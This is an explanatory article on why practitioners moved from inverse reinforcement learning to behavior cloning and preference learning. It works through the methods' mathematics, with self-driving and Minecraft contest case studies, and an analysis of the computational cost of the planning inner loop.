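# Why practitioners moved from inverse reinforcement learning to direct imitation and preference learning

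## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what was it expected to deliver?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores situations, and searches for behavior that earns a high total score. IRL instead starts with recorded behavior, usually a person's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A planner can then use that reward function to control a car, a robot or a piece of software. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the idea to 1964 work in control theory.

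Many practitioners have since moved to behavior cloning or preference learning. Behavior cloning copies the demonstrated actions without learning a reward. Preference learning still learns a reward, but infers it from people's choices between outcomes.

### One driver, three ways to learn from her

A driver crosses the same city to work every morning. At each junction she turns left, turns right or goes straight, and each choice affects which ones she faces next, so a turn that looks slow may lead to a fast road.

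The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines by five parts. A state is the situation at one moment, which for a driver choosing a route is her junction, the time and the traffic. An action is a turn. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, since the bridge road at 8:15 leads into a queue only on some mornings. The reward function scores states, or states together with actions, for example by subtracting one point for each minute on the road and four for a toll. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

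A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A driver's policy covers more than her route, because it also specifies what she does when a bridge is closed. The value of a policy is the average discounted total reward it earns, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone performing the task, such as the GPS trace of one morning's drive, which contains the driver's turns but not her reasons for them.

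Behavior cloning treats such traces as examples, each pairing a state with the turn she took there, and fits a model that predicts the turn from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique behind image classifiers, and it produces a policy. The method is older than IRL. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN among its first successes. In that Carnegie Mellon project of the late 1980s, a neural network with five hidden units learned to map camera images to steering actions.

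IRL takes the same traces as input, usually along with the dynamics, which here are the road map and its traffic patterns. Arora and Doshi formally define the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP whose reward is missing. For this driver, the inferred reward might penalize a minute in a queue twice as much as a minute of free driving, and penalize tolls enough that she would take a fairly long detour to avoid one. A planner then computes a good policy for that reward.

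In preference learning, she doesn't need to drive. Someone shows her pairs of possible trips and asks which trip in each pair she would rather have. The learner fits a reward function that scores the preferred trips higher, and reinforcement learning or planning turns the reward into a policy. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a well-known system of this type, Deep RL from Human Preferences, which learned from people's comparisons of paired video clips. Teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward took 750 comparisons.

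| Method | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Recorded trips | A policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded trips, usually with the dynamics | A reward function, then a policy by planning |
| Preference learning | Choices between trips | A reward function, then a policy by reinforcement learning or planning |

The last two rows are closer to each other than either is to the first. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as two kinds of evidence about one hidden reward, and add less obvious kinds, such as a person pushing the robot away or turning it off. A practitioner who moves from IRL to preference learning still infers a reward, but from different evidence, while one who moves from IRL to cloning no longer infers a reward at all.

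### Ng and Russell's statement of the problem

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in the form that later work adopted: extract a reward function from observed, optimal behavior in a Markov decision process (MDP). They had in mind helping a machine learn a skill from an expert (the literature's word for whoever gives the demonstrations) and helping a scientist find out what a natural system is optimizing.

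Their first step was to characterize all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the resulting condition for a finite number of states. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is a₁. The expert's policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every state. R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities for action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an agent that behaves as the expert does. So the inequality compares two averages: the value of the states that the expert's action leads to, and the value of the states that some other action leads to. For the driver, it requires that at no junction would a different turn, followed by her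 usual driving, have left her better off.

The inequalities are linear in R, so standard linear programming can solve them quickly. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, as do many others, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for picking one. They favored rewards that put the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best, and among those they favored small rewards, with zero reward in most states. Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what a real application has.

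This takes much more work than copying the driver's turns, but Ng and Russell justified it by arguing that the reward describes what an agent is meant to do better than the policy does. The Gradient quotes them calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task. A policy for a large city must specify an action for every junction under every traffic condition, whereas the reward behind it might consist of three penalties, for a minute in free-flowing traffic, a minute in a queue and a toll. If the city closes the bridge, many of the policy's actions become useless, but the penalties still describe what the driver wants, and a planner with the new map can use them to find a new route. Arora and Doshi likewise argue that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact.

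In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) called this claim the presupposition on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests. They offered it as a reason to try learning the reward, without experimental evidence at that point.

### Matching an expert without finding the true reward

Abbeel and Ng started from the practical difficulty of specifying a reward function. A highway driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down how much weight each factor should get. They reported that engineers who needed such a reward function adjusted it by hand until the behavior looked right.

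Their method assumes that the designer can at least list what might matter. Each item on the list is a feature, a number computed from the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of k feature values and w the list of unknown weights. Because the reward is a sum, the weights can move outside the average, and the value of a policy π becomes

value of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

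The vector μ(π) contains the policy's "feature expectations," which are how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. These are the only properties of the policy that affect its value.

Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that the commuter averages 15 free-flowing minutes, 5 queuing minutes and 1 toll per trip. If her true weights are −1, −2 and −4, her average trip scores −29. If they are −1, −1 and −10, it scores −30. A learned policy that uses quite different streets but has the same averages will match her score under these or any other weights. The learner can therefore do as well as she does under her true weights without learning what they are.

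The learner only needs to match the expert's feature expectations approximately. The difference in value between learner and expert is w · (μ(π) − μ(expert)), which cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations. If the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, a learner whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's has a value within ε of hers. However, Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward includes something the list of features leaves out, the loss grows in proportion to the size of the omission.

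The algorithm that finds such a policy starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. A designer can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection by inspection, or mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng stress that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the true ones, and that their guarantee covers only the policy's performance.

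They tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid in which a few of 64 regions carried hidden rewards and 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. It approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than three simpler methods of copying the expert's actions needed. The comparison measured only how many demonstrations a learner needs, and the IRL learner did not have to learn the grid's dynamics from them.

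The second test was a highway simulator with 15 features describing which lane the car was in and how far away the nearest car in that lane was. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which avoided collisions above all, and "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, the authors found that the algorithm reproduced every style. They had no score to report because the experiment had no true reward. The learned weights mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee this for individual weights. A collision had a weight of −0.0767 for the nice style and +0.2340 for the nasty one.

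### Later families of methods

Research after 2004 produced several families of methods, which differ mainly in how they handle the many rewards that fit the same behavior. Maximum-margin methods, which include the two above, choose the reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Bayesian methods, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions. Maximum-entropy methods, introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008), assign every possible course of behavior a probability that rises with its reward, which allows for noisy and imperfect demonstrators. Adversarial methods train a policy against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning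 and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's reward already worked as a classifier of this kind.

### The five promised advantages

Across this literature, researchers gave five main reasons to infer a reward when they could have copied the actions.

1. Transfer to new settings. A reward should remain correct when the roads, the vehicle or the starting point change, and a planner should be able to derive new behavior from it. Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for foot placement from demonstrations so that its planner could handle different terrain. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list running the same reward on different hardware.

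2. Fewer demonstrations. A short list of weights should take less data to pin down than an action for every state. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows with the number of features, and, as slides from the University of Toronto spell out, it does not depend on the number of states or on how complicated the expert's policy is.

3. Performance above the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximize the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". A planner that has the reward could succeed where the expert slipped, while a perfect copy would repeat the slip. The Gradient expected IRL to play an important part in learning policies beyond human capability.

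4. A readable statement of the goal. Someone can inspect a list of weights and see that a collision counts against the driver, which is much harder to read off a table of turns. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) regard a transparent description of existing behavior as a principal challenge for anyone who wants to improve it.

5. A way to specify objectives that nobody can write down. Abbeel and Ng's case was "driving well", which people can do and cannot define. The most ambitious version concerns human values as a whole: Owain Evans and a co-author, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, credit Russell above all with proposing IRL as a method by which AI systems could learn them.

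## Did practitioners in fact abandon it?

Practitioners have only partly abandoned inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Most recent planning and forecasting methods for self-driving cars learn by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the top entries in two open Minecraft contests relied on imitation, sometimes combined with hand-written code. But Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, reported in 2024 that it still learned a reward from human driving, and the robotaxi company Motional published a new IRL planner in 2025.

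Abandonment could mean that companies deploy fewer systems built on IRL, that teams have replaced it, or that a field never adopted it even though it would have suited the problem. Current practice looks the same whether a field dropped IRL or never adopted it, but only a field that dropped it has tried it and found it inadequate.

Counting papers does little to distinguish these cases. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that interest in IRL "fluctuated over time" and that recent work continues to explore it. Of the 31 papers they review in depth, five are on IRL, seven on behavior cloning and seven on adversarial imitation. They chose the 31 papers themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence about the literature as a whole, and they also depend on how IRL is defined. Many researchers count adversarial methods as IRL because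 the classifier serves much the same purpose as a reward, and by that definition twelve of the papers are on IRL.

Researchers often cite computation as a reason IRL is hard to use. Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *GoIRL*, describe the reinforcement-learning step inside IRL's training loop as a bottleneck that makes larger problems difficult. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that most IRL work leaves the user to train a policy on the finished reward, which again takes a lot of computation. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists computational intractability beside a 2020 IRL study of highway driving. An engineer's account of removing IRL from a working product would be better evidence than these researchers' complaints. The closest account comes from Motional, and it gives different reasons.

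The record also varies a good deal by field.

| Field | What IRL achieved | Common practice in 2025–2026 | Replaced or never adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopters and legged robots | Helped set rewards for aerobatic flight and foot placement | For legged robots, mostly reinforcement learning in simulation with hand-written rewards | Apparently replaced |
| Route choice | Predicted drivers' routes and destinations | Google has trained a route reward for Google Maps with IRL | Not replaced |
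| Road-user forecasting | Beat selected supervised models on two benchmarks | Mostly supervised learning | Rarely adopted |
| Driving planners | Tuned costs better than engineers did by hand; drove in Las Vegas traffic | Imitation and reinforcement learning, often with a score for each candidate path | Partly replaced |
| Robot manipulation | Learned neural-network costs from demonstrations | Mostly cloning | Mostly replaced |
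| Games (Minecraft) | Second place in a 2021 contest | Cloning plus scripts, as of the 2022 contest | Rarely adopted |
| Medicine | Described how clinicians make decisions | Mainly a research tool | Apparently never adopted in routine care |
| Language models | Little in its classic form | Imitation of text, then rewards learned partly from comparisons | Never adopted in its classic form |

The verdicts on helicopters, legged robots, route choice and medicine are the least certain, because they rest on familiar examples rather than a survey of each field. The manipulation row goes back to *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the first IRL method of the deep-learning era. Self-driving cars have the fullest record, and IRL and imitation have competed most directly there.

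### Self-driving cars

A conventional driving planner compares many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so such a planner can already use the reward that IRL learns. Bagnell (2015) noted in *An Invitation to Imitation* that engineers usually designed these cost functions by hand.

IRL did well as a replacement for that hand-tuning. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, compared learning from demonstrations with hand-tuning, both in simulation and on a live vehicle, and found that learning produced better driving and took less of the expert's time. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, used maximum-entropy IRL to tune the reward of a planner that handles both high-level decisions and detailed motion. They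 compared the resulting paths with human ones and reported that the learned rewards did better than expert-tuned ones.

Baidu applied the idea to Apollo, its open-source driving platform. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a tuning system for Apollo that was built around a variant called rank-based conditional IRL and collected and labeled its own training data. The paper reports that the tuned planner performed well in simulation and on public roads. Apollo was a serious deployment for its time. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that its planner ran on dozens of vehicles and had covered about 68,000 kilometers by May 2018. That distance shows that the planner worked, but we can't tell from it how much the IRL tuning contributed.

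In all of these systems IRL supplied the weights for a planner that engineers had already built, but Motional gave it a larger role. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe DriveIRL as the first learning-based planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. DriveIRL generates a varied set of candidate paths, discards those that fail a simple safety check, scores the rest with a neural network, and follows the path with the highest score. Motional trained the network on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas and tested the planner on the Strip, among hotel pickup zones and cars that cut in or braked abruptly.

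Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe the successor, whose scorer Motional trained on 1,360 hours of driving. For each recorded moment, the program generates a set of candidate paths and marks as correct the one closest to what the human driver did, leaving out any that would have hit another road user. The network gives each candidate i a score zᵢ, and the probability of the correct one is

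P(correct) = exp(z_correct) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Suppose the car could brake gently, brake hard or hold its speed, and the network currently scores these options 2, 1 and 0. Gentle braking then has a probability of about 0.67. If the human braked gently, training adjusts the network to raise that probability. An extra factor in the training objective gives more weight to moments the network gets wrong.

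This is the maximum-entropy model from the previous section, but it covers a short list of paths instead of every path the driver could have taken. The candidates do not depend on the scores, so planning does not have to be repeated each time the scores change. This removes the computationally heavy loop that researchers complain about and leaves a classification problem.

DriveIRL is also fairly close to behavior cloning. Both methods fit a network to many hours of human driving by ordinary supervised learning, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that DriveIRL has some of cloning's safety problems, so the safety driver had to take over several times. The main difference is that a cloned policy outputs one action or path, while DriveIRL's scorer can rank any set of paths that another program proposes. Engineers can therefore exclude dangerous paths before the scorer ranks them, which made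 DriveIRL substantially safer.

TreeIRL changes the program that proposes the paths. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones more. The search needs its own reward, which Motional wrote by hand, with a weight of 10 on collisions, 0.2 on acceleration and 0.05 on jerk (how sharply the acceleration changes). The hand-written reward is mainly responsible for safety and progress, and the learned one for comfort, though each also helped on the other's measures.

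Tomov and colleagues, who all worked for Motional, tested TreeIRL in more than 7,000 simulated scenarios and on over 500 miles of road around Las Vegas. They report that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared. It controlled only the car's speed along its lane, not its steering. But a company was doing new work on IRL in 2025 and testing it on real roads, which makes it hard to believe that everyone had given up on it.

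Motional paused its commercial service in 2024 and rebuilt its software around what it calls a Large Driving Model, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai’s Ioniq 5 robotaxi is finally ready to hit the streets* (2026). It is now moving toward end-to-end planning, in which one learned system handles perception, reasoning and control. Its chief executive, Laura Major, described the change as a way to "scale in a cost-efficient way" (Chea, 2026, *Motional to roll dice in Las Vegas for Ioniq 5 robotaxi launch*). She was explaining the move away from a modular design, in which separate programs perceive, decide and steer, and a learned reward was only one part of that design. She was also wary of the pure end-to-end approach, which she called a "90 percent solution" for routine driving that raises safety concerns in unusual situations. It is unclear whether the redesigned system still uses the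 IRL scorer.

Aurora gives the clearest account of a company that kept a learned reward. In *AI Alignment*, a post on the company's website, Bagnell (2024) describes a planner that proposes many possible behaviors and ranks them, repeating the process many times a second. Aurora learns the ranking from expert driving by looking for the reward that makes the human's choice most probable. Bagnell credits maximum-entropy IRL and a related method called LEARCH (Learning to Search) for the core techniques.

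Demonstrations are only one of Aurora's sources, though. Expert drivers may never have met a car coming the wrong way down an interstate, so their recordings contain little or nothing about how to respond. Aurora therefore adds people's labels on simulated tests and fixed rules such as staying on the roadway. Bagnell justifies the rules by arguing that it is "slow, expensive, and error-prone to learn what can simply be designed". His post contains no test results, and he is not neutral, since he had worked on these methods for years before writing about Aurora's. But the post does show that one planner can combine IRL, labels from people and hand-written rules.

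Elsewhere in the field, practitioners have shifted toward methods that do not infer a reward. Zheng (2024) writes that imitation and reinforcement learning "have dominated" planning in recent years, and that behavior cloning is the most common form of imitation. Many newer planners still score whole candidate paths, however. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) describes a family of end-to-end systems that work from raw sensor data, produce many candidates and choose the one with the highest score. *ZTRS* (2025) presents a planner of this type that uses no imitation and learns by reinforcement learning from recorded driving data. Scoring paths does not by itself make a planner an IRL system, because the scores need not come from demonstrations.

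IRL has a different history in the related problem of forecasting, in which a self-driving car predicts where other vehicles and pedestrians will go. Pei and colleagues report that most advanced forecasting methods use behavior cloning, even though IRL seems well suited to the problem because people on a road usually have goals. They knew of no IRL method besides their own on the public leaderboard of Argoverse, a large forecasting benchmark. Some researchers have moved closer to language modeling. MotionLM, a 2023 forecaster presented in slides by Vanhoucke, treats trajectories as sentences in a vocabulary of movements.

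Poor accuracy does not seem to explain the low adoption here. Pei and colleagues built an IRL forecaster that scored 1.796 on Argoverse's main measure, against 1.840 for the best of four supervised models. That measure, where lower is better, is the distance in meters between the true endpoint and the endpoint of the best of six predicted paths, plus a penalty for low confidence. On the nuScenes benchmark, the forecaster's average error over the best of five paths was 0.86 meters, against 1.02 for the next best model.

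Pei and colleagues chose which models to compare. Their own model is a hybrid in which IRL selects rough routes on a grid and a network trained by supervised learning turns those routes into precise trajectories. They shrank the grid from 100 by 100 cells to 25 by 25 to save time. When they removed the final refinement step, the Argoverse score worsened to 1.828, which was still better than the scores of all four competitors. So the IRL part seems to have helped, but it needed supervised learning to fill in the detail.

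### The Minecraft contests of 2021 and 2022

Companies rarely publish fair comparisons between IRL and its alternatives, but the MineRL BASALT contest came closer to providing one. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest's four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, build a scenic waterfall, pen up animals without disrupting a village, and build a village house. The organizers supplied a short description and recorded human demonstrations for each task, but no reward function. Teams could use any method.

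People judged the results by watching pairs of videos and choosing the agent that had done the task better. A rating system like those used for chess players turned thousands of these choices into scores. The organizers adjusted the scores so that the average on each task was zero, then averaged each agent's scores across the four tasks. Before awarding prizes, they retrained the leading agents from the teams' code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. They ran the contest again in 2022 (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*).

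| Year | Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | Imitation for navigation, plus scripts | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian | IQ-Learn, a form of IRL | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | Imitation, after a reward model failed to help | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Organizers' baseline | Behavior cloning | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp | Imitation for movement, plus object detectors and scripts | 0.73 |
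| 2022 | UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | Improved behavior cloning | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Organizers' baseline | Behavior cloning | −0.32 |
| 2022 | KAIROS | IQ-Learn plus human preferences | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | Reward model from human preferences | −0.38 |

Each year's scores are relative to that year's entrants, so a 0.6 in 2021 and a 0.6 in 2022 would not mean the same thing.

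The 2021 winner, KAIROS, combined two trained networks with a hand-written program. One network was trained on about 82,000 labeled images to recognize caves, animals, water and other features, and the other was trained to copy how people moved around. The program decided when to switch between subtasks. In the cave task, for example, it ended the attempt when the first network identified with high confidence that the agent had reached a cave.

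The obsidian team used IQ-Learn on every task, with few changes between tasks. IQ-Learn represents the reward and the policy in a single function, which avoids the nested loops of earlier IRL. The team also gave the agent a memory, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall instead of wandering off. The team's result is the best for IRL in either contest, but it does not test the main argument for learning a reward, which is that the reward can be used to plan for a changed world or a new goal. The team used the policy that IQ-Learn produced and did not plan with the reward.

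NotYourRL tried preference learning by training a reward model to predict which of two video clips was better. The model's predictions matched the labels more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But when the team trained an agent on that reward, they saw no improvement in its behavior, so they submitted the agent they had trained by imitation.

The labels probably explain much of this. The team ran short of time, so it generated them automatically, without human judges. The labels always ranked human players above agents, trained agents above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. A model could score well on them by learning what human play looks like, without learning what makes a good waterfall. Shah and colleagues suspect that the examples were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. The result is therefore weak evidence against learning from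 real human preferences.

The order of the top three means little. The organizers estimated a standard deviation of around 0.7 for a typical entry's rating on one task, far more than the 0.06 between each of the three and the next. KAIROS also owed its win to one task, the waterfall, where it scored 2.81. It scored close to zero on the others. Over those other three tasks, obsidian would have averaged 0.74, NotYourRL 0.69 and KAIROS −0.05. All three finished well ahead of the cloning baseline, so simply copying the demonstrations was not the best available method, even in a contest where imitation did well.

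In 2022 the organizers gave teams a much stronger start with VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around the Minecraft world, and more than 600 hours of demonstrations. The top three entries all used VPT together with imitation. GoUp, the winner, added object detectors and scripts for the parts of each task that its members could describe in code. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the situation most like the current one and copied what the human had done there. The voggite team stayed with cloning but gave more weight to rare, important actions, such as pouring out the bucket of water.

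Both 2022 entries in the table that learned from human preferences finished slightly below the cloning baseline. One came from KAIROS, the previous year's winner, which had replaced its scripts with a method that combined IQ-Learn with people's choices between videos. These methods were clearly no better than cloning, though the margins were too small to show that they were worse. No entry came close to the two expert human players, who scored 2.43 and 2.17.

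Independent advisors awarded research prizes to both preference-learning teams, and Milani and colleagues praise KAIROS for following the contest's intent, which was to encourage learning from human feedback. On the leaderboard, however, a team with a few months could gain more from a script than from an ambitious learning method, and KABasalt had to put much of its effort into making incompatible software work together. The finalists also had to train agents for all four tasks within four days on a single graphics processor. That left little room for a method that must collect comparisons, fit a reward to them and then run reinforcement learning, so the 2022 ranking is better evidence of what works quickly than of what would work best with more time.

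## Why does planning inside the learning loop cost so much?

Classic IRL solves a planning problem every time it revises its estimate of the reward, which may happen hundreds of times. Without a short list of fixed candidate paths like Motional's, this means computing how someone with the estimated reward would behave in every situation.

### Maximum-entropy IRL step by step

The planning is easiest to see in maximum-entropy IRL. If the dynamics are deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the probability of a whole trajectory τ rises exponentially with its total reward:

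P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

Here f(τ) holds the feature totals of one trajectory, and the weights w turn them into a total reward. Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over every possible trajectory, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory with a total reward one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The logarithm of a trip's probability is w · f(τ) − log Z. When the weights change, the first term changes at the rate f(τ), and log Z changes at the rate of the average feature totals that the model itself predicts. So the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight, is

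gradient = expert's average feature totals − policy's average feature totals

It reaches zero when the two averages match, which is also the goal of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Guess the weights.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for those weights, which favors better actions without always taking the best one.
3. Roll the policy out, or calculate where it goes, to get its average feature totals.
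4. Subtract those totals from the expert's.
5. Move the weights a small way in the direction of the difference and go back to step 2.

In an invented example, the commuter has two routes. The bridge takes 15 free-flowing minutes and 5 queuing minutes, and has 1 toll. The ring road takes 25 free-flowing minutes and 5 queuing minutes, with no toll. The first guess at the weights is −0.1 for each free-flowing minute, −0.2 for each queuing minute and −1 for the toll, so both routes score −3.5 and the policy takes each half the time. It averages 20 free-flowing minutes, 5 queuing minutes and 0.5 tolls per trip. In the recordings, she takes the bridge on eight mornings out of ten, so her averages are 17, 5 and 0.8. The gradient is her averages minus the policy's, which is −3, 0 and +0.3. After a step of one hundredth of that, the weight on free-flowing minutes falls to −0.13, the weight on the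 toll rises slightly to −0.997, and the probability of taking the bridge rises from 50% to about 58%.

Two routes need no planning, but three choices at each of 20 junctions make about 3.5 billion sequences of turns, too many to list at every update. Step 2 avoids the list by computing values for junctions, using three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

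π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state, s′ is the next state, and π is the soft-optimal policy. These equations also cover random dynamics, for which the trajectory formula needs a correction to avoid counting lucky outcomes as choices. Each junction's value depends on the values of the junctions after it, so a planner has to sweep over the whole map repeatedly until the values stop changing. Changing one weight can change every value. This planning inside the learning loop is called the inner loop. Economists face the same nesting when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices.

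### What the planning costs on a small map

The amount of computation depends on the number of states. In an invented example, a map has 10,000 states with 4 actions each. A backup computes Q once for one state and action, so one sweep through the map takes 40,000 backups. If the values settle after 200 sweeps, each plan takes 8 million backups. With 500 reward updates, each requiring a new plan, training takes 4 billion backups.

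A cloning run on the same map might go through 5,000 demonstrated state-action pairs 50 times, for a total of 250,000 training evaluations. That is 16,000 times fewer than the number of backups in the IRL run, but each evaluation takes far more arithmetic. A backup on a map takes perhaps ten arithmetic operations, while one training evaluation of a neural network with a million weights takes about six million. On these rough figures, the cloning run does almost 40 times as much arithmetic as the IRL run, so the inner loop is not a major obstacle on a small map with known dynamics.

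Each new destination needs a new plan, so if the recorded trips go to 100 destinations, every reward update takes 100 plans and the total rises to 400 billion backups. A service like Google Maps has far more roads and destinations than that. After training, each further destination takes another 8 million backups, while a cloned policy produces an action in one evaluation, though it may fail to reach a destination absent from its recordings.

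Planning is even harder for physical machines. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into ten levels gives 100 trillion states. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) calls trying to match the expert over the entire state space a fundamental barrier to using IRL on such systems.

### When the dynamics are unknown

A backup uses the average value of the next state, so the planner has to know where each action leads. A road map supplies this information, but nobody has written down how the nuts, the cup and the gripper will move when a robot pours almonds. The learner then has to try actions on a robot or in a simulator to see what happens, instead of calculating the results. Trials on a robot can also break things. *Guided Cost Learning* reports that a robot cracked a plate while using a hand-written reward to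 learn to put plates in a dish rack.

Trial and error also requires exploration, since the learner may have to find good behavior by chance before it can improve on it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that in the worst case the number of trials standard IRL needs grows like |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps in the task. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is about a trillion. Such a task resembles a combination lock, where a nearly correct sequence earns no reward and gives no hint of the right one. Most real tasks are easier, but the result supports their argument that IRL turns imitation, a fairly easy problem, into a hard one that the learner must solve repeatedly. They add that the inner loop can be efficient where a good planner already exists. Driving companies had such planners,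 which may help explain why IRL lasted longer in that field.

### Attempts to shrink the inner loop

*Guided Cost Learning* replaces the sum over all trajectories with a sample. The robot runs its current controller a few times, and the learner uses those motions to estimate Z and the policy's side of the gradient. The controller does not produce motions with the probabilities that the model prescribes, so the learner weights each one by exp(total reward) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that the controller would produce it. The estimate is good only if the sample includes motions that score well, and which ones do depends on the reward that the learner is still trying to find. The method therefore repeatedly collects a few motions, updates the reward on everything collected so far, and improves the controller slightly. All the reward updates happen during a single run of policy learning,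 whereas the older methods needed a separate run for each update.

The team tested this on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task. The robot poured almonds successfully in 84.7% of attempts. But when the researchers kept the learned reward and trained a new controller on it for a new cup position, success fell to 34%, because the reward was accurate only near the motions the robot had sampled. A reward for placing plates did carry over, with 100% success. For the harder tasks, the team's remedy is to keep the controller and discard the reward, even though the reward was the main thing IRL was supposed to provide.

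IQ-Learn, the method behind the best IRL entry in the Minecraft contests, removes the separate planning step by learning Q directly. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the fact that Q already determines the soft-optimal policy through the equations above. It determines the reward too, because rearranging the first equation gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of V(s′)

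If a left turn is worth −20 to the commuter and the junction it leads to is worth −17, then, ignoring discounting, the reward for the turn itself must be −3. So the learner can adjust just the function that assigns these values until it explains the demonstrations, and the policy and reward follow from it. The shortcut is exact only when there are finitely many actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate the policy.

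The drawback is that Q mixes the reward with the dynamics, so closing the bridge would change Q. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but they acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics and cannot simply be moved to a new setting. Swamy and colleagues object that such methods use data to learn the dynamics, then subtract them again. They also doubt that the methods would recover a consistent reward from demonstrations recorded under different dynamics.

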